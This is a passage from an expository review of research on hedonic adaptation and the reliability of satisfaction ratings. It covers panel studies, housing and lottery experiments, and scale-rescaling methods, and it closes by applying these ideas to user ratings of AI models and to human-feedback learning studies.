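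Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, point out that the study does not show that lottery winners are no happier than anyone else or that paralysed people are as happy as the able-bodied, though many writers cite it as proof of both. The accident victims were significantly less happy than the controls, and the winners were slightly happier, by an amount that could be chance. With 22 people in each group, a difference has to be about 0.6 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, so the study would usually have missed a moderate but real gain.

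The main problem is that adaptation is a change within a person over time, and each person rated their present happiness only once. More interviews of the same kind would not have solved this. The accident victims, who averaged 2.96, might have dropped to 1 and recovered most of the way, or dropped to about 3 and stayed there. We also don't know how happy they were before their accidents. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, suggest that outgoing people may be more likely to do things that cause spinal injuries. If so, the victims may have started out happier than the controls, and the gap between the groups would understate how much happiness they lost.

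*Navigating life's twists and turns*, a 2025 study, found weaker links between the characteristics of life events and people's well-being when the events were further in the past. This fits adaptation, but the study has the same problem as the older work because it compared different people at one point in time.

National averages are no easier to interpret. In 1974 Richard Easterlin pointed out that incomes had risen over time but average happiness had not, a finding that became known as the Easterlin paradox. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe how this seemed to confirm an implication of the hedonic treadmill, that no policy can make a population happier. But average happiness could also have stayed flat because people compare their incomes with their neighbours', which were rising too. Researchers need to follow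 individuals over time to separate these explanations.

### The same people, year after year

The German Socio-Economic Panel asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. Clark and colleagues used twenty years of its data, with more than 130,000 answers from people aged 16 to 60. For unemployment, their equation is:

satisfaction = a + b × X + θ₀U₀ + θ₁U₁ + … + θ₅U₅

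Here a is the person's own usual level, and X stands for other circumstances, such as income and health. U₀ is 1 if the person has been unemployed for less than a year and 0 otherwise, U₁ does the same for one to two years, and so on up to U₅ for five years or more. If people never adapt, all the θ values should be about equal. If they adapt completely, the later ones should be zero. Someone who finds a job no longer counts as unemployed, so the estimates describe people whose situation stayed changed. Clark and colleagues treated marriage and widowhood in the same way:

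| Event | First year | Third year | After five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, men | −0.76 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.15 |
| Marriage, men | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Marriage, women | 0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Widowhood, men | −1.02 | −0.27 | 0.31 |
| Widowhood, women | −1.02 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Men who had been unemployed for five years or more still showed 68% of the initial drop in satisfaction. The figure for women was 28%, but it is based on only 33 observations and could be zero. The gain from marriage and the much larger drop among widows had both disappeared by the third year. After controlling for whether they were working, being laid off lowered men's satisfaction by 0.25 in the first year and had no effect by the third. Men therefore seem to recover from being laid off but not from remaining unemployed.

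Clark and colleagues conclude that people adapt fully to five of the six events they studied, with unemployment as the exception. But some of the results don't fit the two-line rule, under which the signal from a lasting change never crosses zero. Men who had divorced at least five years earlier were 0.56 points more satisfied than usual. Mothers were 0.18 points above their usual level in the year of a birth and 0.20 below it by the third year. Other things in the divorced men's lives had probably changed too, and caring for a two-year-old is different from caring for a newborn.

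People also react before an event happens. Men were 0.49 below their usual level in the year before a divorce and 0.07 below it in the year after. A researcher who compared just those two years would conclude that divorce made men happier. This fits Kimball and Willis's prediction that people respond when they learn of an event, although an unhappy marriage may also explain the low level before divorce.

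Averages can also hide lasting changes in individuals. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, followed changes in marital status among more than 24,000 people over 15 years. On average, people moved back towards their old level of satisfaction, but individuals differed substantially. If half of all newlyweds became permanently one point happier and the other half permanently one point less happy, the average effect would be zero even though nobody had adapted.

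More recent evidence on marriage also suggests a brief effect. *Mapping Life Satisfaction Over the First Years of Cohabitation Among Former Singles* (2025) studied people in Britain and Germany who had lived alone and then moved in with a partner. One year after moving in, those who had married were 0.23 standard deviations more satisfied than those who had not, but at two years there was no significant difference. Even the one-year difference is weak evidence, because the main statistical test showed no consistent effect of marriage.

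### How much of a disability's effect remains

Disability is harder to study, because a person's health may improve or worsen after it begins. Oswald and Powdthavee used a British panel survey in which people rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7, and looked at those who were too disabled to work. They had at least five consecutive years of answers from 61 of these people. Average satisfaction was about 4.8 in each of the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later.

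For the full sample, they estimated:

satisfaction = a₁ × D + a₂ × P + a₃ × D × P + other factors

D is 1 if the person is disabled now, and P is the share of the previous three years that they spent disabled. The effect of a new disability is a₁, and the effect after three full years is a₁ + a₂ + a₃. For people who could still manage everyday activities such as housework and climbing stairs, the effect went from −0.407 to:

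−0.407 − 0.055 + 0.266 = −0.196

About half of the drop remained. For people who could not manage at least one of these activities, the effect shrank from −0.600 to −0.406, so about two thirds remained.

These estimates compare each person only with themselves in other years. When Oswald and Powdthavee used a method that also compares disabled people with everyone else, they no longer found adaptation, and the effect of severe disability went from −0.96 to −1.06. They think this probably explains why the psychologist Richard Lucas found essentially no adaptation in the same surveys. Comparisons between people can mislead if those with long-lasting disabilities were less satisfied to begin with. But the within-person estimates also vary with the sample. Among people who answered in every year of the panel, more than 60% of the drop from severe disability disappeared, instead of about a third.

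The age at which a disability begins may also matter. A textbook chapter on the psychology website Replication Index (2026) concludes that acquired disabilities often cause lasting declines in life satisfaction, but that people born with a disability often report higher well-being than those who acquire one later. Its explanation is that people born with a disability form their goals around it, while others have to give up goals they already had. On this view, people need new goals they can reach, as well as time, for their reference point to move.

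*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combines data from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people and eight kinds of family and work events. It separates judgments about life, such as life satisfaction, from feelings, such as mood. For most events, the effects on judgments were stronger and more consistent than the effects on feelings. The adaptation rate for life satisfaction may therefore not apply to a star rating, which could reflect a judgment, a mood or both.

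### New houses in Latin American slums

Job loss and disability were not randomly assigned in any of these panels. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning a lasting improvement at random. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied TECHO, a charity that builds small wooden or aluminium houses for very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. The houses have 18 square metres of floor space and no bathroom or kitchen, but they keep out rain and insects much better than the cardboard and tin shacks they replace.

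TECHO couldn't build for everyone, so it held a lottery in each settlement. It offered a house to 57% of the 2,373 eligible households, and over 85% of those accepted and received one. It also built in two phases but held the follow-up surveys for both at the same time. By then, families from the later phase had lived in their houses for about 16 months on average, and families from the earlier phase for about 24. Galiani and colleagues measured the effect of the offer in each phase, as the extra percentage of households that were satisfied:

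| Satisfied with | Without an offer | Gain at about 16 months | Gain at about 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53% | 20 points | 8 points |
| Floor | 37% | 20 points | 15 points |
| Walls | 30% | 29 points | 13 points |
| Roof | 32% | 29 points | 17 points |
| Protection from rain | 29% | 25 points | 13 points |

After eight more months, the gain in satisfaction with quality of life was 12 points, or 60%, smaller. This experiment is evidence against Frederick and Loewenstein's suggestion that people don't adapt to changes in basic necessities. It also suggests that people adapt at different rates to different parts of the same house. The gain in satisfaction was 55% smaller for walls but only 25% smaller for floors, though this difference could be due to chance.

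The 60% figure is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 2 points to a loss of about 22, although a separate test narrowly rules out complete adaptation. The figure also comes from comparing different families in different settlements, and TECHO did not choose at random which settlements came first. Families in the two groups of settlements had reported similar satisfaction before building began, which makes the comparison more credible.

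The point estimates also don't fit steady fading. If the gain shrinks to 40% of its size every eight months, then a gain of 20 points at 16 months implies a starting gain of 20 / 0.4² = 125 percentage points, which is impossible. Either the fading sped up after the first year, or the true loss is smaller than 12 points. (Counting only whether people call themselves satisfied could also distort the timing.)

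Wear and tear might explain part of the loss. Interviewers inspected the rooms and found that walls had improved 6 points less in the earlier phase, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They found almost no such difference for roofs, although satisfaction with roofs also faded.

Satisfaction rose even among households that weren't offered a house, from about a quarter before building began to about half at the follow-up. Without this control group, a researcher would have credited the new houses with a gain of about 45 points at 16 months, more than twice the real effect. Developers who compare ratings before and after releasing a new model could make the same mistake.

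### Swedish lottery winners, a decade later

Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini studied a much larger sample of lottery winners. They surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players in autumn 2016, according to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor, or roughly $230,000 at 2011 exchange rates. Prize sizes are random, so small-prize winners and non-winners make a good comparison group.

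The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, even over a decade after winning. They were also slightly happier, but the difference was not statistically significant. The money had a strong effect on satisfaction with personal finances but none on satisfaction with health or relationships.

This result and the housing experiment's can both be right, because the two studies looked at different stages. The lottery players had won between 1994 and 2011 and were surveyed in 2016, so even the most recent winners had had the money for about five years. If their satisfaction had jumped at first and then lost 60% of the gain within two years, the survey would have missed the whole decline. The Swedish study is good evidence that some of the gain lasts, but it doesn't show what share was lost. Some of the gain also remained in the housing experiment, but nobody knows whether it lasted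 for ten years.

The two changes were also very different in size and kind. A TECHO house cost less than $1,000 and was a one-time improvement, whereas a lottery winner can keep buying new things or working less. Most of the Swedish winners still had a significant part of the money after ten years, and many had cut their hours. Some of their lasting satisfaction could therefore come from a series of small new gains.

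The type of question also matters. Lindqvist thinks people answer a question about happiness mostly by how they feel at the moment, and a question about life satisfaction by whether they have what they can reasonably ask of life. This would explain why the lottery win had a clearer effect on life satisfaction, and it agrees with Luhmann and colleagues' finding that life events affect judgments more than feelings. But the housing families also rated their quality of life, so the type of question can't be the main reason their gain faded.

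The TECHO families seem more likely to have compared their new houses with what they had become used to than with their neighbours' houses. TECHO replaced only a small share of the homes in each settlement, so the families could still see many worse houses around them after two years. If they had judged their own house mainly against those, most of the gain should have lasted.

### Comparing events that fade at different speeds

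If a bereavement hurts badly for a year and a stroke hurts a little for life, a researcher who wants to compare them needs to combine the size and the length of each effect. Kimball, Nunn and Silverman (2015), in *Accounting for Adaptation in the Economics of Happiness*, propose a way to do this. They describe a person's happiness t years after an event as:

H = a + β_P + β_T × e^(−δt)

Here a is the person's usual level, β_P is a part of the effect that lasts, and β_T is a part that fades at rate δ. The half-life, the time in which half of the fading part disappears, is 0.69/δ years. They estimate all three numbers separately for each event, while controlling for income and wealth. They then add up the effect over the rest of the person's life:

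total = β_P / (d + r) + β_T / (d + r + δ)

The yearly chance of death, d, is 0.057 in their sample, and r is an interest rate of 0.05, which makes later years count for less. A lasting one-point effect therefore adds up to 1/0.107, or about 9.3, while one that fades with a half-life of a year adds up to about 1.25.

Kimball and colleagues applied this to a survey that interviews Americans over 50 every two years. They built a happiness score from 0 to 100 out of four questions about mood in the past week, and found:

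| Event | Fading part at first | Lasting part | Half-life (months) | Total, fading part only | Total, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −5.7 | −0.2 | 7 | −4.5 | −6.6 |
| Heart attack | −4.0 | −0.4 | 9 | −4.1 | −7.4 |
| Cancer | −7.6 | −0.6 | 3 | −3.0 | −8.7 |
| Stroke | −4.3 | −1.7 | 7 | −3.4 | −18.9 |
| Widowhood (spouse had life insurance) | −24.5 | 1.3 | 12 | −30.2 | −18.5 |

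The usual method, which estimates a single average effect for all the years after an event, makes unemployment look slightly worse than cancer or a heart attack. Kimball and colleagues report that the order reverses once they account for adaptation, as the last column shows. This reversal is uncertain because the gaps are smaller than the standard errors. The total for cancer is only 2.1 points worse than the total for unemployment, while the standard error of cancer's lasting part alone is 2.8. For heart attacks, the gap is 0.8 and the corresponding standard error is 4.1.

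The order also depends on what happiness is supposed to measure. If happiness at each moment shows how well life is going at that moment, both the lasting and fading parts of the effect count. But Kimball and colleagues base their model on Kimball and Willis's theory, in which the first burst of feeling already reflects everything the person expects to gain or lose. On that theory, counting the lasting part too would double-count some of the loss. If only the fading part counts, unemployment again ranks as worse than cancer or a heart attack, and also worse than a stroke.

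Unemployment has almost no lasting effect in Kimball and colleagues' study of older Americans, while the unemployed German men in Clark and colleagues' study stayed dissatisfied for years. Differences between the studies could explain this even if older Americans don't adapt better. Clark and colleagues measured life satisfaction among people who were still out of work. Kimball and colleagues measured recent mood and included everyone who had become unemployed, many of whom presumably found another job or retired.

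The method is most useful for effects that infrequent surveys nearly miss. After a mother's death, happiness fell by about 14 points, but half of this drop was gone in less than two months. An interview at a random time in the first year would find, on average, only about a fifth of the initial drop. The usual method found practically no effect of a parent's death. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) similarly reports that knowing when an event happened to within three months instead of twelve gives a clearer view of adaptation, especially to bad events. A company that logs ratings every day is better able to detect such short-lived effects, provided it also knows when each user's service changed and how that user rated it before.

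It would still need a separate estimate for each kind of change. Suppose a researcher has ratings only from the third year after each event and doubles every estimated effect to undo adaptation, which would be about right for moderate disability. For German men, the estimated effect of unemployment would then be −1.17, although the first-year effect was only −0.76. The estimated effect of marriage would be 0.04, compared with 0.31 in the first year.

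## Tests of whether feelings or only answers return to normal

Almost all the evidence on lasting changes comes from survey answers. When those answers drift back to their old level, people's feelings may have done the same, or people may have changed how they turn feelings into answers.

### Three reasons for the same ratings

After an improvement that lasts, a rating can return to its old level in three ways:

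- The feeling fades. The person feels no better than before the improvement.
- The standard rises. The person still feels better, but now demands more before they count themselves as satisfied. This is Kahneman's satisfaction treadmill.
- The numbers change meaning. The person still feels better and is still more satisfied, but uses a lower number for the same degree of satisfaction.

Suppose three people use an assistant that improves and stays improved. Satisfaction is the person's feeling minus their standard, and at first everyone uses a 5 to mean zero satisfaction:

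| | Feeling | Standard | Satisfaction | Number used for zero satisfaction | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All three, just after | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A year later, feeling faded | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A year later, standard rose | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A year later, numbers changed | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Each of the three people gives a rating of 5, then 7, then 5 again. A hedonist would say only the first has lost the benefit. Someone who thinks welfare consists in life satisfaction would say the first two have.

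The numbers can change meaning because surveys define them loosely. On the Cantril ladder, a common survey question, 10 is "the best possible life for you" and 0 is the worst. If people discover that better lives are possible, a 10 comes to stand for more. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe this with a formula:

rating = (h − k) / d

Here h is the person's underlying satisfaction, k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up, and d is how much the scale has stretched. At the start k is 0 and d is 1, so a person whose h is 8 gives a rating of 8. If the scale stretches by 10%, they give a 7.3. If it instead shifts up by 2 points, they give a 6. Prati and Senik use "rescaling" for both a tougher standard and a change in how people use the numbers. They contrast it with the hedonic treadmill, in which the feeling itself fades, and show that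 ratings alone can't distinguish the two.

### Asking people to re-rate their past

If people have changed how they use the scale, they should rate their past differently now than they did at the time. In 1959, Americans rated themselves an average of 6.58 on the ladder. In 1964, interviewers asked a new sample where they had stood five years earlier, and the average was 5.92, 0.66 lower.

Faulty memory may explain some of this gap. To estimate how much, Prati and Senik questioned 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming the scale would barely move in that time. People rated their life of two weeks earlier 0.12 points lower than they had at the time. Subtracting this from 0.66 leaves 0.54. If the whole scale shifted up by that amount, the 1964 average of 6.81 would be 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

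Prati and Senik repeated this in five-year steps up to 2008. Reported satisfaction showed no clear trend within any of the three survey series they used. Corrected satisfaction roughly doubled if the scale only shifted, and rose to about 2.5 times its 1959 level if the scale only stretched. The correction can also show a decline. Ukrainians reported the same satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, before the full-scale Russian invasion, but after correction for a shrinking scale, their satisfaction had fallen by almost two points.

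However, a low re-rating fits all three explanations. In the table above, the person whose numbers changed would now rate the old assistant at 3. So would the person whose standard rose, if they judged their old feeling by their new standard. The person whose feeling faded should say 5 if they remember how they felt. But Easterlin argued that people instead remember their old circumstances and judge them by what they want now. This person has got used to the better assistant and would dislike going back, so they might also say 3.

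The correction also assumes that the average memory error is the same however far back people look. Prati and Senik tested this by asking 557 people in Britain about their past income, and found the same average error after one year and after two. But income is easier to remember than satisfaction, and the American series depends on memories from five years back. Prati and Senik's earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, found that happy people overstate how much their lives have improved and unhappy people overstate how much theirs have got worse. Similarly, the accident victims in the 1978 lottery study rated their past lives higher than the controls rated theirs. They may have used a more lenient scale or idealised what they had lost.

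For individual life events, the choice between a shift and a stretch matters a great deal. Prati and Senik used West German data from the 1980s, when the survey asked people every year about their present satisfaction and their satisfaction a year earlier:

| Event in the past year | Effect on reported satisfaction | Corrected for a shift | Corrected for a stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
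| Birth of a child | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Becoming unemployed | −0.84 | −0.74 | −0.50 |
| Bereavement | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.04 |

Bereavement is either worse than it appears or almost harmless, depending on the assumption, though the data include only 70 cases. These and a few other life events explain 1.5% to 2.2% of the variation in the corrected scores, compared with 1.1% for reported satisfaction. This better fit is weaker support than it seems because, if the scale only shifts, the corrected change is the difference between two answers from the same interview, plus a constant. Newlyweds who assume that marriage must have made them happier will therefore improve the fit whether or not it did.

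Many people say that their scales move. When Prati and Senik asked Americans directly, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 38% said it was the same and 20% said it was lower.

### Fixed examples and fixed endpoints

Other methods avoid relying on memory by asking everyone to rate the same thing. An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person's life. If one respondent rates that life at 7 and another rates it at 5, they probably use the scale differently. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) use calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 online workers, and these differences were correlated with demographic characteristics.

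Their model gives each person a shifter, for where they centre their answers, and a stretcher, for how widely they spread them. Suppose two questions have true answers of 40 and 80, and someone answers 50 and 70. Both pairs are centred on 60, but this person's answers are only half as far apart as the true ones. If they rate their own life at 65, which is 5 points above the centre, the corrected figure is 10 points above it, or 70.

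These are differences between people at one time. To study adaptation, researchers would need to ask the same people the same calibration questions before and after a change. Even then, people may not see a fixed example the same way. *It must be awful for them* reports that raters' own health affected how sharply they distinguished between mild and severe illness. Lung patients whose own health was between that of two described cases rated the two quite differently, which is consistent with patients using their own health as the reference point.

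Another approach is to fix what the ends of the scale mean. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment by Peter Ubel and others in which older adults rated their own health. They gave higher ratings when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" rather than perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the top was labelled only "perfect health", they apparently thought of people their own age. A chronically ill person might similarly rate their life by comparison with other patients.

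Lacey and colleagues tested whether patients merely use higher numbers than healthy people do. They asked 265 lung patients, 366 people with diabetes and 456 people with neither disease to rate 25 conditions, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (an ideal quality of life). The ratings also gave each person's ranking of the conditions. If patients were only using higher numbers, they should have rated every condition higher and ranked their own disease in the same place as healthy people did.

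Patients rated and ranked their own disease higher than healthy people did, but all three groups gave the same average rating across the full list. Lung patients and people with diabetes rated each other's disease much as healthy people did. So patients' higher ratings of their own disease did not come only from using the numbers differently.

This is good evidence against a general change in how patients use the scale. But the study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that patients' feelings recovered. Patients may just know more about what the disease is like. The study also doesn't show whether patients use a special standard for their own lives, as Ubel's older adults did.

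Researchers can also ask people about their mood at many moments instead of asking how satisfied they are with their lives. In the example above, the person whose feeling faded would report a mood of 5, and the person whose standard rose would report a 7. If people also change what they mean by the numbers they give for mood, momentary reports have the same problem as life satisfaction.

Luhmann and colleagues' combined data show that most events have stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgments about their lives than on their feelings. If rising standards fully explained the return to normal, events should affect feelings for longer than they affect judgments. The data therefore suggest that rising standards don't explain everything, although questions about mood may simply be less sensitive to life events.

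### Bond and Lang's objection

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, raise a more basic objection. Many surveys offer ordered categories, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and the order doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose all users of assistant A are pretty happy, while half of assistant B's users are very happy and half are not too happy. The winner depends on what each category is worth:

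| Value of the three categories | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

With three categories and no assumptions about these values, we can rank two groups' average happiness only if nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest category and nobody in the other group chooses the highest. The happier group's share in the top category must also be at least as large as the other group's share in the middle one. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings and could not rank the groups in any of them without further assumptions.

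Researchers often assume that happiness has a normal distribution within each group. But even this secures the ranking only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose h is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The measure e^(ch), with c positive, puts everyone in the same order, but its average is:

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

A larger spread now raises the average, so a group with a lower μ can overtake one with a higher μ.

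One of their cases is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered vouchers to families in public housing so they could move to less poor areas. Those who moved look happier, with 26.2% very happy and 17.4% not too happy, compared with 24.2% and 28.8% in the control group. If happiness is normally distributed, though, the control group also has a wider spread, and a c of 1.33 is enough to make the averages equal. The resulting distributions of happiness are less skewed than that of American incomes. A few people in the control group could be happy enough to raise its average to that of the movers, and a survey with three categories can't rule this out.

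Some findings are harder to overturn, such as the finding that disability makes people less happy. To reverse it, Bond and Lang had to assume that the distribution of happiness is more skewed than that of American wealth.

Bond and Lang also tested whether people use the categories the same way when disabled as when not, using the British survey in which Oswald and Powdthavee had found partial adaptation to disability. People seemed to need less underlying satisfaction to tick the top boxes in years when they were disabled. On the estimated scale, someone needed a satisfaction of 7.73 to tick the highest of the seven boxes when not disabled, but 6.74 when disabled. A person at 7 would therefore tick box 7 if disabled and box 6 if not.

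Bond and Lang conclude that at least some of the apparent adaptation to disability is a change in reporting. Their estimate depends on assuming a normal distribution and on fixing the two lowest thresholds at the same values for both groups. It also compares years of disability with other years, rather than early years of disability with later ones, so it can't show what share of the recovery is real.

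### Do people use scales evenly?

Bond and Lang allow any spacing between categories, but people may use only some spacings. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measure how uneven a scale is by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring categories by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means all the gaps are equal, and 1 means a single gap covers the whole range. For example, if the four steps on a five-star scale are worth 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the range, the score is about 0.26.

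In experiments with several methods, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people spaced the categories on their scales only slightly unevenly. They then reanalysed more than 28,000 estimated effects from 73 published economics papers on well-being. About 60% of the results could change sign under some spacing of the categories, but only about 25% could under a plausible one. Results from natural experiments and precise estimates were less likely to change sign. Differences in feeling between people who choose the same category also seem to be a minor problem, since discrete and continuous versions of a life satisfaction question gave nearly identical results.

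The relative size of two effects is much less reliable. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that even modest unevenness in the steps of the scale could greatly change estimates of how much income it takes to offset unemployment. An estimate of adaptation also compares the sizes of two effects, the initial one and the later one. Suppose someone's rating falls from 8 to 4 and recovers to 6. If the steps are equal, the person has recovered half of the loss. If the steps between 4 and 6 are worth twice as much as those between 6 and 8, the person has recovered two thirds. Either way, the person has partly recovered, provided they still use the scale in the same way. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat changes in how people use the scale as a separate problem, which their main results don't address.

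Comparing medians also avoids Bond and Lang's objection, because the comparison doesn't depend on the spacing of the categories. Response times may help too, because people tend to answer faster when their feeling is further from the border between two categories.

Some people answer life satisfaction questions using only a few focal values, such as 0, 5 and 10 (Barrington-Leigh 2024). Education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. As a result, researchers have underestimated the effect of income on life satisfaction, and the effect of education has looked small or even negative.

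Another reply is that people's ratings of their feelings predict what they do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations from three countries over four decades and found that a single number for feelings predicted behaviour better than a combined set of economic and social variables. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods later, and the relationship was fairly close to linear.

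So the ratings clearly contain information, but possibly about change. An employee may leave a job that has just gone from excellent to good, while another stays in a job that has been mediocre for years. A better test for rescaling would be whether the same rating predicts the same behaviour years after an event as it did before. If a 5 comes to stand for a better feeling than it did before the event, fewer of the people who give a 5 should leave their jobs.

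### How much adaptation could be rescaling?

No study in this literature gives the percentage of the return to normal that occurs in feelings rather than only in answers. For national trends, the possible range is very wide. Prati and Senik say that reported satisfaction is the right measure if nobody rescales, and that their corrected series is right if nobody adapts. They consider both assumptions implausibly extreme and think the truth lies in between.

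For individual events, rescaling probably explains some of the measured adaptation but not all of it. In *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, Kaiser (2021) found in British data that events typically shift how people use the scale in the same direction as their satisfaction, so people whose lives get worse become more lenient raters. The effects were particularly strong for unemployment and widowhood. But Prati and Senik cite a check by Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer, who concluded from part of the German data on remembered satisfaction that rescaling could not fully explain how satisfaction changes around major events.

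A shift toward more lenient ratings looks like adaptation only if it is gradual. Suppose a loss permanently lowers someone's satisfaction by 4 points, and the person immediately starts rating 1 point more leniently. Their rating drops by 3 points and stays there, so the loss looks smaller than it is, but there is no recovery that could look like adaptation. If the person instead becomes more lenient gradually, the rating rises again after the initial drop while the feeling does not.

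A control group removes only the changes in scale use that both groups share. In the TECHO experiment, the comparison with families who weren't offered a house accounts for a general change in what people called satisfactory, but not for a change caused by living in a better house. Some families may have enjoyed their new roofs as much as ever but stopped calling them satisfactory because their standards for roofs had risen.

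### Stars and thumbs

Star and thumbs-up/down ratings are even less well defined than the ladder, because nobody tells users what the best possible answer would be. A user who has seen what a newer chatbot can do may give four stars to an answer they would have given five a year earlier. A reward model trained on both years' ratings could go wrong in the same way as one trained on ratings from users with different standards.

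A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also carries less information than a number. Bond and Lang show that estimating both the average and the spread of a normal distribution takes at least three categories, and testing whether two groups use the categories in the same way takes at least four. A thumbs rating has only two. Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers get a thumbs-up one month and 70% the next, and that satisfaction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in the first month. Average satisfaction may have fallen by 0.32, or users may have raised their threshold for a thumbs-up by the same amount. Or the average and the threshold may have stayed the same while the answers became more uneven, raising the standard deviation of satisfaction to 1.6.

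Unlike survey researchers, developers can store old answers and show them to the same users again, so they don't have to rely on memory. If a user now gives the same answer fewer stars, the answer can't have got worse, so the user may enjoy it less, demand more or use the stars differently.

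## How people's ratings of AI systems depend on expectation and change with use

Most of the evidence on lasting changes concerns money, jobs, health and housing. Studies of AI systems are newer and cover weeks or months instead of years. But researchers can hold an AI system fixed, assign it at random and ask for ratings after every use, which they can't do with a life event such as marriage.

### Training a virtual dog

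In an early experiment on teaching by reward and punishment, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*). After every step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

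The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route. In the third round every dog took the detour. These were the trainers' reactions to its first step:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
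|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers who had seen worse behavior tended to praise the same step that the others tended to punish. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. That might have been because the trainers were tired, but tiredness can't easily explain why praise would turn into punishment.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage function:

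A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. V is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the learner's normal behaviour, and V acts as the reference point. Suppose a dog can choose between three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. The formula then produces three patterns that animal trainers use:

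- Differential feedback: larger improvements earn more praise. If the dog nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one earns 5 and the best one earns 10.
- Diminishing returns: praise for a good action shrinks as the learner adopts it. If the dog picks the best action half the time and the worst otherwise, the best action earns 5. Once it picks the best action 90% of the time, that action earns only 1.
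- Policy shaping: a mediocre action earns praise while it is an improvement and punishment later. The middle action earns 5 from a dog that usually picks the worst action, and −5 from a dog that usually picks the best.

This account fits the experiment only partly. A dog that had always taken the detour was behaving as usual, so its advantage was zero, yet trainers gave it an average rating of −18.3. They may also have compared its route with the perfect one they wanted, which would resemble the fixed aspiration level in Dubey and colleagues' simulations. The data firmly support only the difference between the bad dogs and the other two groups.

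MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH, around this idea. It makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, rather than trying to maximise total feedback, so the behaviour stops changing when the praise stops. An older method, TAMER, treated feedback as a fixed score for each action, and in one robot task it unlearned a good behaviour when the praise tapered off. The researchers taught a small robot five behaviours with COACH.

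*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that the learning algorithm COACH can settle on a worse plan when later rewards should count for less, because it ignores the discount factor. The paper also proves that a modified version converges when the feedback is the immediate reward, whether the action was correct, or the advantage (how much better the action was than the agent's average behavior). The proofs assume a perfectly consistent trainer, but the dog trainers' scores varied widely.

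A trainer also has a different purpose from a chatbot user, which is to change what the learner does next. Trainers may therefore praise progress that they don't particularly enjoy. To find out whether enjoyment itself changes with use, researchers have to ask users.

### Four weeks with a warm or a reserved chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this kind. The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, was, meaning how much it joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and showed interest in the bond with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, which they could strengthen or reverse smoothly from +1 (warmest) to −1 (coldest). Users could not easily talk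 the model out of its setting.

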